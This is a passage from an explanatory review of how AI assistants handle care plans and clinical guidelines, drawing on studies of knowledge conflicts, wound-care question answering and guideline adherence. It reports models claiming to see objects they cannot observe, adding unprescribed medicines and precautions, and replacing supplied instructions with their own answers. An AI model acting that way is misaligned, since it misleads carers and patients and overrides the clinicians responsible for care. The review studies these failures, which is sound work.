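For example, one rule recommends the drug for people with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function. Another excludes people whose low blood pressure is causing symptoms. Each rule is reasonable, but a patient with all three conditions falls under both.

Xie and Du write that 90.6% of the conflicts were local, which they attribute to multimorbidity, the presence of several diseases in one person. The counts in their table give 94.1% (2,442 of 2,594), and the paper does not explain the difference. Local conflicts are the large majority by either figure. Only 37 pairs gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients.

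The numbers are a poor measure of how many patients are at risk, because they count pairs of rules. A single warning about low blood pressure is counted again for every recommendation it overlaps. A doctor would also see many of these pairs as a recommendation and its exception, and would follow the warning, but only after reading both. Line selection opens only one guideline, so it could copy the kidney recommendation perfectly and miss the warning.

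Guidelines also seldom consider the order in which a person's problems arose. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, illustrates this with a published case. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat was taking potassium, diltiazem (a drug for the heart and blood pressure) and furosemide (which makes the body pass more fluid). Her feet were swollen, she was unsteady on her legs, and she often didn't take her medicines as prescribed.

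The diltiazem was causing the woman's swelling, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was making her low potassium worse. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which somebody mistakes a side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug for it. Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that cites guidelines and other medical literature. It recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. The woman's own physician had replaced the diltiazem with losartan and reduced the furosemide, which worked for both her heart condition and the swelling. Two versions of ChatGPT for health professionals also missed the cascade.

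This is one patient, and Kaul and Khurshid chose her case to expose a flaw. They acknowledge that their examples involve "a fair amount of scientific uncertainty". The case also gives less support than it seems to for letting the model question the instructions. The description contained all the facts needed to spot the cascade, and swelling is a well-known side effect of diltiazem. The assistants probably had the relevant knowledge and did not apply it, so permission to question the guidelines might have made no difference.

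Kaul and Khurshid's other experiment is more encouraging. They gave Gemini a drug's official label and asked whether the drug could help a patient with an inflamed pancreas. Gemini said the drug would be ineffective, although it had worked for that patient. Gemini changed its answer when they added the published report of the case, and it still correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose illness came from alcohol. A model may be better at questioning a document when it has a second document to compare it with.

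### A model that can overrule a wrong plan can overrule a right one

The instruction that Mrs Hale must have no thin fluids is unusual, so it may look like a mistake to a model that judges it by what suits most people. Zhou and colleagues found that invented exceptions and contraindications (reasons why a patient must not have a treatment) were among the most damaging falsehoods, overturning 64.1% of correct answers. Developers could train models to resist these falsehoods, but a good care plan contains many genuine exceptions worded in the same way.

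*MedMisBench* cannot show whether a model would tell the two apart, because general medical knowledge supported the correct answer to every question by design. A model that ignored every added sentence would therefore do well on the benchmark but would still recommend a glass of water to Mrs Hale.

Linzmayer and Elhadad come closer to testing whether models can tell true claims from false ones, because they included both. When given a true claim, all three models chose the correct option more than 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time when given fabricated clinical evidence and 49% of the time when given a bare assertion. It can therefore tell true claims from false ones to some extent, but not well enough to be trusted with the decision. The comparison also overstates this ability, since the true claims often supported an answer the model would have given anyway.

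Other work points to similar limits. Xie and Du gave four language models pairs of rules, and the best of them, GPT-5, found 18.6% of the conflicts. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which even strong models struggled to find errors in medical text, possibly because the task seldom appears online or in textbooks. It also reports that better prompts improve the results. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

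Models also raise objections that specialists reject. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write questions from cancer patients, each containing a false assumption, along with the information needed to correct it. Cancer doctors reviewed 888 of these and kept 585. They rejected items mainly for two reasons. Some corrections contradicted a decision the patient's doctors had already made, for example by saying that surgery was not the only option when the patient was already undergoing it. In other cases, the right advice depended on something the question left out, such as the patient's age. An assistant that overruled Mrs Hale's therapist would make both mistakes.

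The same study also supports the case for more questioning, because the models it tested failed to object when they should have. None of these models, which are all now old, fully corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions that survived the doctors' review. However, some of the objections that models wrote for the dataset were misplaced.

### Questioning an instruction and replacing it

Much of the disagreement between the strict view and this one depends on whether the model questions an instruction or replaces it. Questioning means reporting the instruction as written, explaining what seems wrong, and referring the carer to someone who can change it. If the model gives the carer a different instruction, that is substitution, even when there is a good reason for the change.

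| Mrs Hale's plan | The assistant replaces the instruction | The assistant questions the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Paracetamol: two 500 mg tablets, 8 times a day" | "Give two tablets every 8 hours." | "The plan says 8 times a day. That is 8 g, and the usual adult maximum is 4 g. Check with the pharmacist before giving any more." |
| "No thin fluids" | "Give it with a glass of water." | "The plan says no thin fluids. If you think her swallowing has changed, ask the therapist. Keep thickening her drinks until then." |

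The replacement for the paracetamol instruction matches what the prescriber intended only by chance, because the prescriber might equally have meant 4 times a day.

Suppose the plans in a hypothetical care home contain 1,000 instructions, 20 of them wrong. The model flags 16 of the wrong ones (a detection rate of 80%) and 49 of the 980 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 5%). If it replaces every instruction it flags, and always replaces a wrong one with a right one, it corrects 16 errors but introduces 49, leaving 53 wrong instructions instead of 20. If it only questions them, and the person responsible resolves each query correctly, 4 errors remain. That person has to answer 65 queries, about three-quarters of them unnecessary.

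Replacement reduces the number of errors only when:

share of instructions that are wrong × detection rate > share that are right × false-alarm rate

In this home, replacing instructions would correct 1.6% of them and introduce errors into 4.9%. If a tenth of the instructions were wrong, replacement would help, because it would correct 8% and introduce errors into 4.5%. The argument for letting a model overrule care plans therefore depends on the plans being bad or the model being very selective about what it replaces. Comparing these percentages also treats all errors as equal, although giving 8 g of paracetamol is worse than thickening a cup of tea unnecessarily.

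A model can be allowed to question care instructions without being allowed to add its own advice. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes a model that explains hospital discharge notes to patients. In one failure it recommended anti-nausea medicines that nobody had prescribed, and in another it added precautions from its own knowledge. The paper raises the question of whether strict adherence to the note is always best and calls the precautions reasonable in that case, but warns that unsolicited advice without clinical backing can have unintended consequences elsewhere. In both failures, the model gave the patient more to do without questioning anything in the note or indicating who had decided on the additions.

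Questioning an instruction also changes what the carer does. A carer who stops to check the paracetamol instruction withholds a dose, at least for an hour. That does Mrs Hale little harm if she is comfortable, but a similar delay with insulin could harm her. An assistant that raises a doubt has to say what the carer should do in the meantime, and for some medicines that advice is itself a clinical decision. Designs that flag a doubt and pass it to a clinician deal with this only if a clinician is available, and the care worker alone on the night shift may not be able to reach one.

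The person who takes the call may not be able to resolve the doubt from the records either. A pharmacist can correct the paracetamol instruction by looking at the prescription, but somebody has to assess Mrs Hale's swallowing in person to find out whether she still needs thickened drinks.

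## The case that neither source is enough without knowing the person's current state

There are many facts a carer cannot get from a care plan or a medical textbook, such as whether Mrs Hale still needs thickened drinks. The plan sets out the care she should receive, and general medical knowledge covers what usually happens, but neither includes what happened to her this morning.

Suppose the plan is correct and the assistant quotes it perfectly. The carer stirs thickener into a cup of tea, holds it up and asks, "Is this all right for her?" The plan supplies a rule about drinks, but the answer also depends on a fact about this one:

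rule (drinks must be at Level 2) + fact (this tea is at Level 2) → "Yes, give it to her"

Neither better search nor more medical knowledge would supply the fact about the tea. People who hold the third view think many questions in hands-on care are like this one. If they are right, people arguing over whether the plan or the model's own knowledge should prevail often overlook the fact that decides the answer. Those who hold this view want an assistant to work out, before it commits to an answer, whether it still needs to know what the person has already done, what she is holding, or how she is now.

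### Seventy-three patients and a practice wound

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this view. The study recorded the questions older people asked while learning to look after a wound. Its 73 participants, whose mean age was 72.5, were having Mohs surgery, in which a surgeon cuts out a skin cancer and checks the tissue under a microscope. While they waited for the surgeon to close the real wound, they practised the aftercare on a mock wound on the face, using the supplies they would later use at home. The 14 steps included cleaning the wound, putting on Vaseline and a non-stick dressing, and taping the dressing down.

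Each patient wore a smartwatch and talked to a voice assistant that had no camera. A medically trained researcher operated the assistant, playing recorded instructions and replying to questions the recordings did not cover.

Fifty-seven of the patients asked 171 questions. About half (85) were about how to carry out a step. Another 36 were about finding or identifying an object, such as "Is this the tape?", and 24 were requests to repeat or clarify an instruction. Nine were about whether the patient had done a step well enough or could move on, and six were about physical difficulties, such as trouble peeling the backing off the tape. The patients resolved the other 11 themselves.

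That left 160 questions that needed a reply. For 67 of them (41.9%), knowing the current instruction and the whole procedure was not enough. The missing fact was something visible or physical in 45 cases, such as whether a piece of dressing was big enough. It concerned the surroundings in 21 cases and the patient's earlier actions in five, with some questions counted in more than one category. Even a question that sounded like a request for a rule could depend on such a fact. For example, whether a patient needed another cotton bud for the Vaseline depended on how thick the layer already was.

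The same count gives some support to the strict view, because the instruction or the procedure was enough for the other 93 questions. The proportions might well differ elsewhere. The practice wounds did not hurt or bleed, and Bali and colleagues expect unresolved facts to matter more at home. However, the researchers did not tell patients what the watch could perceive. Someone wearing it may assume that it can follow what they are doing and ask "Is this the tape?", which a daughter typing into a chatbot is less likely to ask.

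The share of questions that depended on something visible also varied by patient, as some people were using the assistant to help check what they saw. After one such question, 60.0% of the same patient's next questions also depended on something visible, compared with the 39.6% the researchers would have expected from the steps alone.

Questions that people ask before or after a task are easier for a model. Shelton, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of Artificial Intelligence Platforms for Post‐Operative Mohs Micrographic Surgery Questions*, put 12 common questions about recovery from the same operation to three chatbots, and eight surgeons rated the answers. None of the questions required the chatbot to know what was in the patient's hand. Average accuracy ranged from 3.92 to 4.22 out of 5, and the most common fault was omission. The surgeons gave high marks to answers on the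 signs of infection, which are much the same for everyone, and lower marks where the advice depends on the wound and the surgeon's preferences.

### More guidance, fewer errors and one new kind

Bali and colleagues then gave the 171 questions as text to seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model also received the conversation that led up to the question, starting with the instruction for the current step. The models answered every question three times, with more guidance each time, which produced 3,591 answers.

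| What the model received | Mean error rate |
|---|---|
| General instructions for the assistant, the conversation and the question | 68% |
| The same, plus the complete 14-step procedure | 63% |
| The same, plus the procedure and a four-page aftercare handout that clinicians had vetted | 55% |

Two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote a reference answer to each question using only the information available to the assistant. The team had drawn up five types of error by reading the output of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o then checked all the new answers for these errors:

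| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The medical or procedural advice is incorrect | The model tells the patient that one side of the dressing must face the wound, when either side will do |
| Visual | The model treats something it cannot see as known | "Yes, that appears to be the Vaseline" |
| Premature | The model brings in a later step too early | The patient asks whether to throw the gauze away, and the model adds an instruction to wash the wound |
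| Unanswered | The model does not deal with the question | The patient confuses the gauze with the dressing, and the model just repeats the instruction to use gauze |
| Ignored | The model overlooks something the conversation has established | The patient has cleaned the counter, and the model asks for it to be cleaned |

All seven models did better with the handout than without any guidance, but the best of them still made an error in 39% of its answers. Incorrect advice was the most common type of error for six of the seven, at 41–59% of errors. Visual and premature errors together made up roughly a third. This is a problem for the third view because, even with full guidance, the models' most frequent error was getting the medicine or the procedure wrong, and knowing more about the patient would often not have helped.

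Giving models the procedure also introduced errors. GPT-4o's marking suggested that models jumped ahead more often when they had all 14 steps. The researchers checked the affected pairs of answers by hand and found that 35 answers newly introduced a later step, while 7 stopped doing so. The pattern appeared in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a patient asked only whether the dressing was called "Tefla" or "Telfa". GPT-4.1 gave the correct spelling both times, but with the procedure it also told the patient to remove the gauze. The procedure listed the next step but didn't show whether the patient was ready for it. The handout, which added medical advice, had no such effect.

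The reasoning behind this finding matters more than its size. Seven models answered 171 questions each, which makes 1,197 model-question pairs, so the 35 new errors are about 3%. Many were also mild. In four of the six examples that Bali and colleagues print, the model mentions the later step only as something to do afterwards, as in "Once your hands are clean, you can proceed to the next step". They count this as an error because the patient has to remember the next instruction while still finishing the current one. That is a real burden for some 80-year-olds, but it is much less serious than telling them to skip a step.

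The overall error rates are also approximate. In a random tenth of the answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human reviewers about 84% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Nobody checked how well it sorted errors into the five types, so the share of each type is even less certain. The reference answers came from one clinical setting, and another clinic might have accepted some answers that were counted as wrong.

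### Which side of the dressing faces the wound

The table's example of incorrect advice looks like substitution. A patient preparing the dressing said, "I'm not sure which side is which." Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the newer models the researchers tested later, replied that the shiny, slippery side should face the wound and the textured side outward. The expert answered that either side was fine.

Claude's advice would be reasonable for some other products. For example, the instructions on Medical World's *Allevyn Non Adhesive Dressing* page are to apply the white face to the wound. But the patients were using Telfa, which the medical supplier Cascade Healthcare Solutions lists as having non-stick film on both sides. A model that had learned from many descriptions of one-sided dressings might well give the same advice.

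That would explain where the answer came from, but it is substitution only if the supplied instructions differed, and the published study does not establish that they did. Bali and colleagues print neither the procedure nor the handout, and they do not identify how much guidance Claude had when it gave this answer. There are three possibilities:

- If Claude had a text stating that either side would do, it replaced the instruction with its own knowledge.
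- If the text was silent about sides, Claude supplemented it with a general rule that is wrong for Telfa.
- If Claude had only the conversation, it had no instruction on the point to replace.

Bali and colleagues give "does it make any difference what side" as an example of a question that medical knowledge alone could answer, which suggests that the text didn't cover it. This is only a hint, because a fact can be common medical knowledge and also appear in a handout. The evidence they published doesn't show why the answer was wrong.

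Another incorrect answer may have come from following the instructions too closely. A sticking plaster on the patient's skin represented the wound, and the patient asked whether to take "the bandage" off before washing. GPT-4.1 advised removing it, "according to the wound care instructions". A bandage on a real wound would normally come off first, but removing this one would have removed the simulated wound. If the handout did contain that instruction, GPT-4.1 repeated it faithfully without accounting for what the bandage represented. A strict assistant that displayed the same line word for word would have misled the patient in the same way.

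Of the five error types, only incorrect advice can be a case of replacing care instructions with general medical knowledge, and only when the supplied text settles the point. In a visual error, the model makes up a fact about the room that neither the instructions nor general medical knowledge covers. When a model with the procedure jumps ahead, the later step usually comes from the procedure itself, so the model is relying too much on the supplied text. An unanswered question resembles an omission. The model can also ignore a fact from the conversation without contradicting any care instruction.

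Substitution can therefore explain at most about half of the errors that most of these models made with full guidance. It probably explains far fewer, because incorrect advice also includes misreadings and inventions. Eliminating substitution completely would not have stopped the assistant from confirming packets of Vaseline that it could not see.

### Explicit warnings and newer models

The original prompt did not warn the models about these mistakes. Bali and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that did. The new prompt instructed the models not to infer anything they could not observe, and to offer a description, a criterion or a clarifying question instead. It also instructed them not to move on until the patient had finished the current step. The team retested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and replaced the discontinued models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini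 3.6 Flash.

The mean error rate across all three levels of guidance was 47.5%, compared with 62% in the original test. Half the models were new, so the drop can't all be attributed to the warning. Individual models averaged between 36.3% and 59.1%, and the best combination of model and guidance still had errors in 28.1% of answers. Every type of error still occurred. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 again answered the patient who asked about the Vaseline, "Yes, that appears to be the Vaseline."

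More capable models have since replaced all of these, and tests on other tasks give a better idea of how the leading ones perform. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of patient safety events, and lets them ask for information. A necessary fact was missing from 1,362 of its cases. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 lines asked about one question per case on average, which was usually the right number. Several other models often didn't ask at all, and the three that specialise in medicine effectively never did, so medical training evidently doesn't teach a model to detect missing information. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, asked four or more questions in most cases but seldom about the missing fact.

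*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests 31 models on 333 clinical tasks and lists the questions a model must ask in each. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 90.8% of them and Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9%. Claude Opus 5 met every requirement of a task only 29.4% of the time, the best result of any model. Tool use seems to have been the main obstacle, since Claude Opus 5 completed just 44.1% of that part of the work.

So the best current models can usually find a gap when the task gives them a recognised way to fill it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice medical questions. Adding an explicit option to abstain made models more cautious, whereas larger models and advanced prompting brought little improvement. It is less clear whether this ability would carry over to Mrs Hale's room. The question "This is Vaseline, right?" sounds complete and the easiest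 reply is yes, whereas a missing field in an incident report is easy to notice.

### Finding out with a watch or a camera

Software could try to observe the missing fact instead of asking about it. A watch can pick up sound and movement, and a program can use these to estimate which step of a task the wearer has reached. *PrISM-Q&A* (Arakawa, Lehman and Goel, 2024) passed this estimate to a language model along with the user's question. In the best set-up, the rated quality of the answers rose from 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5 for a skin care task, and from 2.9 to 4.5 for cooking.

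Estimating the step is harder with patients. *PrISM-Tracker* (Arakawa, Yakura and colleagues, 2022) tested this on an earlier, 12-step version of the wound-care practice, with usable recordings from 23 people. The program identified the correct step 56.7% of the time. Dabbing on Vaseline makes very little noise, and the patients varied a lot in how long they took over each step. Accuracy rose by 15.6 percentage points in a simulation where the program asked the patient two questions and got perfect answers.

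Even a perfect tracker would show only which step the patient was on, not whether the dressing covered the wound. A camera might show that, but *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats how far video-capable models are from coaching someone through a task in real time as an open question, and presents a collection of 2,458 videos, totalling 223.7 hours, to measure it. Many people would also refuse a camera, for privacy, while they are washing or using the toilet, which is when they often need a carer's help.

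### Four replies to "Is this the tape?"

When the assistant can't observe the fact, it doesn't have to choose between guessing and refusing. The experts who wrote the reference answers for the wound-care study often changed the kind of help they gave. In 36 of the 171 answers they described the object so that the patient could identify it. In five they gave a test that the patient could apply, such as checking that the dressing completely covered the wound, and in four they asked what the patient meant. Bali and colleagues developed these answers into a scheme with four forms of reply:

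| Reply | Example | When it is suitable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Yes, that's the tape." | The assistant knows that this object is the tape | The patient learns nothing about the assistant's limits |
| Describe | "The tape is white and cloth-like, about an inch wide." | The assistant knows what the tape looks like, and the patient can look at the object | The patient has to judge |
| Ask | "What does the label say?" | The assistant doesn't know which object the patient means, but the patient can read the label | An extra exchange in the middle of the task |
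| Say what it cannot know | "I can't confirm that one. Bring it to your next visit." | Neither the assistant nor the patient can check | The patient is left to judge alone |

The choice depends on who can establish the fact, which varies from person to person. A description of the tape is little use to someone who can't see it properly. Arakawa and colleagues noted in 2022 that swelling and bandages after this surgery can limit both sight and hearing. A person with dementia might forget the description before finding the tape. Bali and colleagues suggest that an assistant could track which replies a patient has managed to act on and adjust the next one, but they have not tested any part of the scheme.

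Some evidence suggests that asking people what they are doing helps. In *Scaling Context-Aware Task Assistants that Learn from Demonstration*, Arakawa, Patidar and colleagues had 20 novices make a latte on an unfamiliar machine with help from an assistant on a watch. One version of the assistant only answered questions, and 27.1% of its replies were inappropriate. The other version also gave reminders and, when it was unsure of the step, asked, "Can you tell me what you are doing?" Its rate was 9.4%, and it interrupted each person only about four times. The reminders and the users' own comments also contributed to the improvement, so the study does not isolate the effect of the questions. A patient holding a dressing in place may also be less willing to answer questions than someone making a latte.

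An assistant that asks has to choose its question well. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes one method, which uses a knowledge graph, a map of how medical facts relate to one another:

1. The program lists the explanations or answers that would fit what the user has said.
2. It finds the missing fact that would best separate them and asks about it.
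3. It rules out whatever the reply contradicts.
4. It repeats the process until it has the facts it needs or the graph offers no further useful question.

If the carer asks whether Mrs Hale can have the tea on her tray, it is useful to ask whether anyone has thickened it, but not whether it has sugar in it, because sugar would not change the answer under her plan. The paper reports encouraging results on two health-related tasks but calls for evaluation with real users, who may not know the answer to the program's question.

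The four replies also work when a carer holds up a cup and asks whether the drink is thick enough. If she has mentioned that it came from a ready-made Level 2 carton, the assistant can answer. Otherwise, it could describe how a Level 2 drink runs off a spoon, or ask how much thickener she used and how much tea was in the cup. None of these replies would establish whether Mrs Hale is swallowing safely this morning. That question can't wait for her next appointment, so the assistant would have to tell the carer to hold back the drink and fetch a nurse.

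Someone still has to decide which facts to check. Mrs Hale's sleepiness, her posture, a new cough and the thickness of the tea could affect whether she can safely take a tablet, but a carer with 40 residents cannot answer a list of questions before every dose. A model could choose the questions from general medical knowledge. The therapist could also write the important ones into the plan, such as "Check that she is awake and sitting upright. If she coughs, stop and call the nurse." An assistant that strictly followed the plan would then pass on these checks with the instruction, though the carer would still have to look at Mrs Hale to carry them out.

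## How often models depart from instructions they have been given

The three views differ on what an assistant should do with Mrs Hale's plan, but all of them depend on how assistants treat the text they are given. In published tests, some models depart from a supplied sentence less than 1% of the time, while others keep their own answer in more than half of the cases where it conflicts with the supplied text. Much of that range comes from researchers counting different things.

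### What to divide by

The substitution rate measures how often the model's own knowledge wins when it could have won:

substitution rate = answers that repeat the no-document answer against the text ÷ questions on which the no-document answer and the text differ

Suppose a care home writes 200 questions about its residents' care plans. Staff first ask the assistant every question without the plan, and its answers differ from the plans on 50 of them. When staff ask again with the plan included, the assistant follows the plan on 40 of those 50 questions, repeats its first answer on 6 and gives a third answer on 4. The substitution rate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%.

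Dividing by all 200 questions would give too low a rate, 3%, because the plan and general knowledge agree on the other 150 questions, leaving the assistant nothing to substitute. An overall adherence score hides the problem in the same way. If the assistant gets those 150 right, it agrees with the plans on 190 of the 200 questions, or 95%. It would score even higher in a home where fewer residents have plans that differ from general knowledge, even if it followed those plans no more reliably.

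The 50 questions also apply to only one model. Another model would give different answers without the document, so staff would have to repeat the first round before testing it. The four third answers also matter because they may be inventions or misreadings, but they need a different remedy.

Few studies report a rate in this form, and none of those below does so for care plans. Some report results similar enough for a reader to work out limits on the rate.

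### When the model's own knowledge wins

*Task Matters* examines how a model's task changes the effect of a conflict between its own answer and a passage it is given. The researchers put each question to a model in several wordings, and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time and rejected the alternatives. They then paired the question with passages that supported the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

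The team tested five small models and GPT-5.2 on five tasks:

| Task | What the model should use | Effect of a contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out the sentence that answers the question | The wording of the passage | Very little |
| Answer from the passage alone | The passage | Every model did worse; GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones |
| Answer from memory and ignore the passage | Its own knowledge | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with plausible passages and to 71.8% with absurd ones |
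| Give both answers and explain the disagreement | Both | Every model did worse |
| Answer from two passages that disagree | Both passages | GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd |

Conflict between the supplied text and a model's own knowledge lowered performance wherever the task needed knowledge. Copying needs hardly any, which is encouraging for the line-selection method that Ive and colleagues tested on hospital guidelines, because the model only has to find the right lines. An assistant that explains a care plan in its own words is doing a task that needs knowledge, and every model had trouble with that kind of task when there was a conflict.

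On the second and third tasks, GPT-5.2's own knowledge interfered when it was told to use only the passage, and the passage interfered when it was told to ignore the passage. Telling a model which source to use therefore helps less than one might hope. When the researchers varied the strength of that instruction, the scores changed but the pattern stayed the same.

The 31-point gap does not measure how often models substitute their own answer for the passage's, because each question had four options and a model that rejected the passage's answer might have chosen something other than its own. The gap also comes from absurd passages, such as one about a dance party on Phobos, and few care plans are that strange.

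A newer test gives much lower figures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 trivia questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. They therefore replaced the sentence with their own knowledge at most 0.9%, 1.6% and 2.4% of the time, and probably less, because the remainder includes answers that matched neither.

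The result changed when the conversation began with the question and the model's own answer. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, supplied the false sentence and asked again. Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

A carer can easily create the same situation. If she asks how to give a tablet, reads "with a glass of water" and only then pastes in Mrs Hale's plan, the assistant has already given an answer and may stick to it. Pasting the plan first may be safer. Once a model had given an answer, it also mattered how well known the fact was. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for about 85% of the obscure facts but only 54% of the well-known ones.

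One independent researcher did this work on trivia and scored the answers with a program that matched words. The results are good evidence that recent models usually accept a short, clear statement. They are weaker evidence about medicine, where developers may have trained models to be more careful about accepting a false claim.

### Health questions with true and false documents

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) used real web documents about health in *HealthContradict*. They collected 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and established the right answers from scientific evidence. They assembled 920 pairs of documents, with one document in each pair supporting "yes" and the other "no". The documents averaged 2,347 words, far longer than the single sentences in the trivia test.

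Each model answered without a document, with the correct one, with the incorrect one, and with both in either order. The table gives the percentage of medically correct answers for four of the eight models:

| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
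| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

Meditron3-8B is a Llama model further trained on medical text. A correct document raised its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 21.6 points. The Llama model it is based on did worse with a correct document than with none.

Six of the eight models are very small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, are old. The scores without a document are also less impressive than they look, because the right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs. A program that always answered "no" would have scored only about ten points below the best model.

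The prompts that included documents instructed the models to answer from them, but Zhang and colleagues scored the answers by medical truth. A model that obeyed the prompt and followed a false document lost marks. This makes it possible to estimate how often GPT-4o kept its own answer against the text:

1. Out of every 1,000 questions, GPT-4o answered 775 correctly without a document and 225 incorrectly.
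2. The incorrect document contradicted the 775 correct answers. With that document, GPT-4o gave 645 correct answers. Even if all 225 of its earlier mistakes had turned into correct answers, it must have kept at least 420 of the 775, or 54%.
3. The correct document contradicted the 225 incorrect answers. With that document, GPT-4o gave only 25 incorrect answers, so it kept at most 25 of the 225, or 11%.

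GPT-4o therefore overrode the text in at least half of the conflicts where its own answer was right, and in at most a ninth of those where its own answer was wrong. People who want models to question instructions could take this as a good sign, because the model partly distinguished true documents from false ones.

This result is less reassuring for Mrs Hale, because a model might treat her plan as it treated the false documents. *HealthContradict* cannot show whether it would, because all its documents make general claims about treatments, while her plan is specific to her.

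### A clinical guideline in the prompt

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), from Google, reports the largest recent test. The researchers used a Gemini model to turn guidelines from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that doctors consult on diagnosis and treatment, into patient cases, and sampled 3,200 of them. Seven Gemini models then wrote a diagnosis and management plan for each case, with or without the relevant guideline.

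The newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced these results:

| Rating | Meaning | No guideline | Full guideline | Condensed excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent | Matches the guideline or is an acceptable alternative | 83.1% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Minor deviation | Not ideal, but safe | 7.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | 9.4% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
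| Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The 92.4% adherence rate can mislead in the same way as the 3% in the care home example, because the model's plan was already adherent in 83.1% of these cases without the guideline. Providing the guideline reduced the share of plans that deviated from 16.9% to 7.6%, so 45% of the deviation remained. With the excerpt, the share fell to 3.8%, so 23% remained.

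Those remaining deviations are not all substitutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted them into four groups, without a clinician's check. As shares of all the plans written with the full guideline, they were:

- **A missing main treatment or test (1.5%).** The model left out an urgent brain scan for an older adult with a severe salt imbalance and neurological changes.
- **A postponed or under-triaged action (1.6%).** A patient with back pain had measurable weakness in the foot, which called for an MRI scan at once. The model usually delayed the scan, as the guideline advises for uncomplicated back pain.
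- **A rule for the wrong group of patients (2.0%).** For joint pain from late Lyme disease, the guideline allowed one type of antibody test, and the model ordered two.
- **A missing secondary check (2.6%).** A 74-year-old woman on long-term, high-dose steroids did not get the drug that would protect her from a particular pneumonia.

The first and last groups are omissions and account for just over half of the deviations. In some of the postponed actions and misapplied rules, which together make up 3.6% of the plans, the model could have replaced the guideline with general medical knowledge. But the back-pain rule appears in the guideline, so the model may instead have followed the wrong paragraph.

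In all these cases, the researchers gave the model the right guideline. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to pick guidelines from a list of 354 titles, its adherence was 88.9% with full texts and 91.3% with excerpts. A care home that searches its own files would face errors from failed retrieval as well as from substitution.

#### Where two editions disagree

Two further sets of cases cover points where general knowledge is likely to be wrong. One has 630 cases in which the guideline had recently changed, and the other has 731 pairs in which the American and international editions give different advice. For example, the American edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low risk of heart disease, but the international edition does not.

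Without a guideline, the seven models averaged 70.9% on cases where the guidance had recently changed, and they often gave the old advice. Providing the updated guideline raised the average by 15 points, to about 86%. On the international cases, providing the matching edition raised the average by 18.9 points to 77.0%, compared with 82.4% on the American versions. The models averaged about 87% on the main set with the full guideline, so the international cases remained harder even with the right text.

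Bergamaschi and colleagues report that some models wrote plans that mentioned NHS pathways or calling 999 but used criteria more typical of the United States. A British carer could easily take this wording as a sign that the assistant had followed the local procedure.

Every model scored lower with the wrong edition of the guideline than with no guideline. In those cases, the models were following text that was wrong for the patient. An outdated care plan could have the same effect.

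#### Google marking its own work

A Gemini model wrote the cases, Gemini models answered them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers, including its own. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the models. All but one of the researchers work for Google.

The team compared the grader's ratings of 200 plans with those of primary care physicians, and 89% matched. The physicians found deviations in 42 plans, 13 of which the grader rated as adherent. The grader also found deviations in 8 plans that the physicians had accepted, so the total number of plans with deviations was similar. The true agreement is probably lower, because the team adjusted the grader to fit these same 200 plans, and the physicians saw an earlier version of its rating before giving theirs. Only one plan in the check contained a major deviation, so the very low rate of major deviations rests on little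 evidence.

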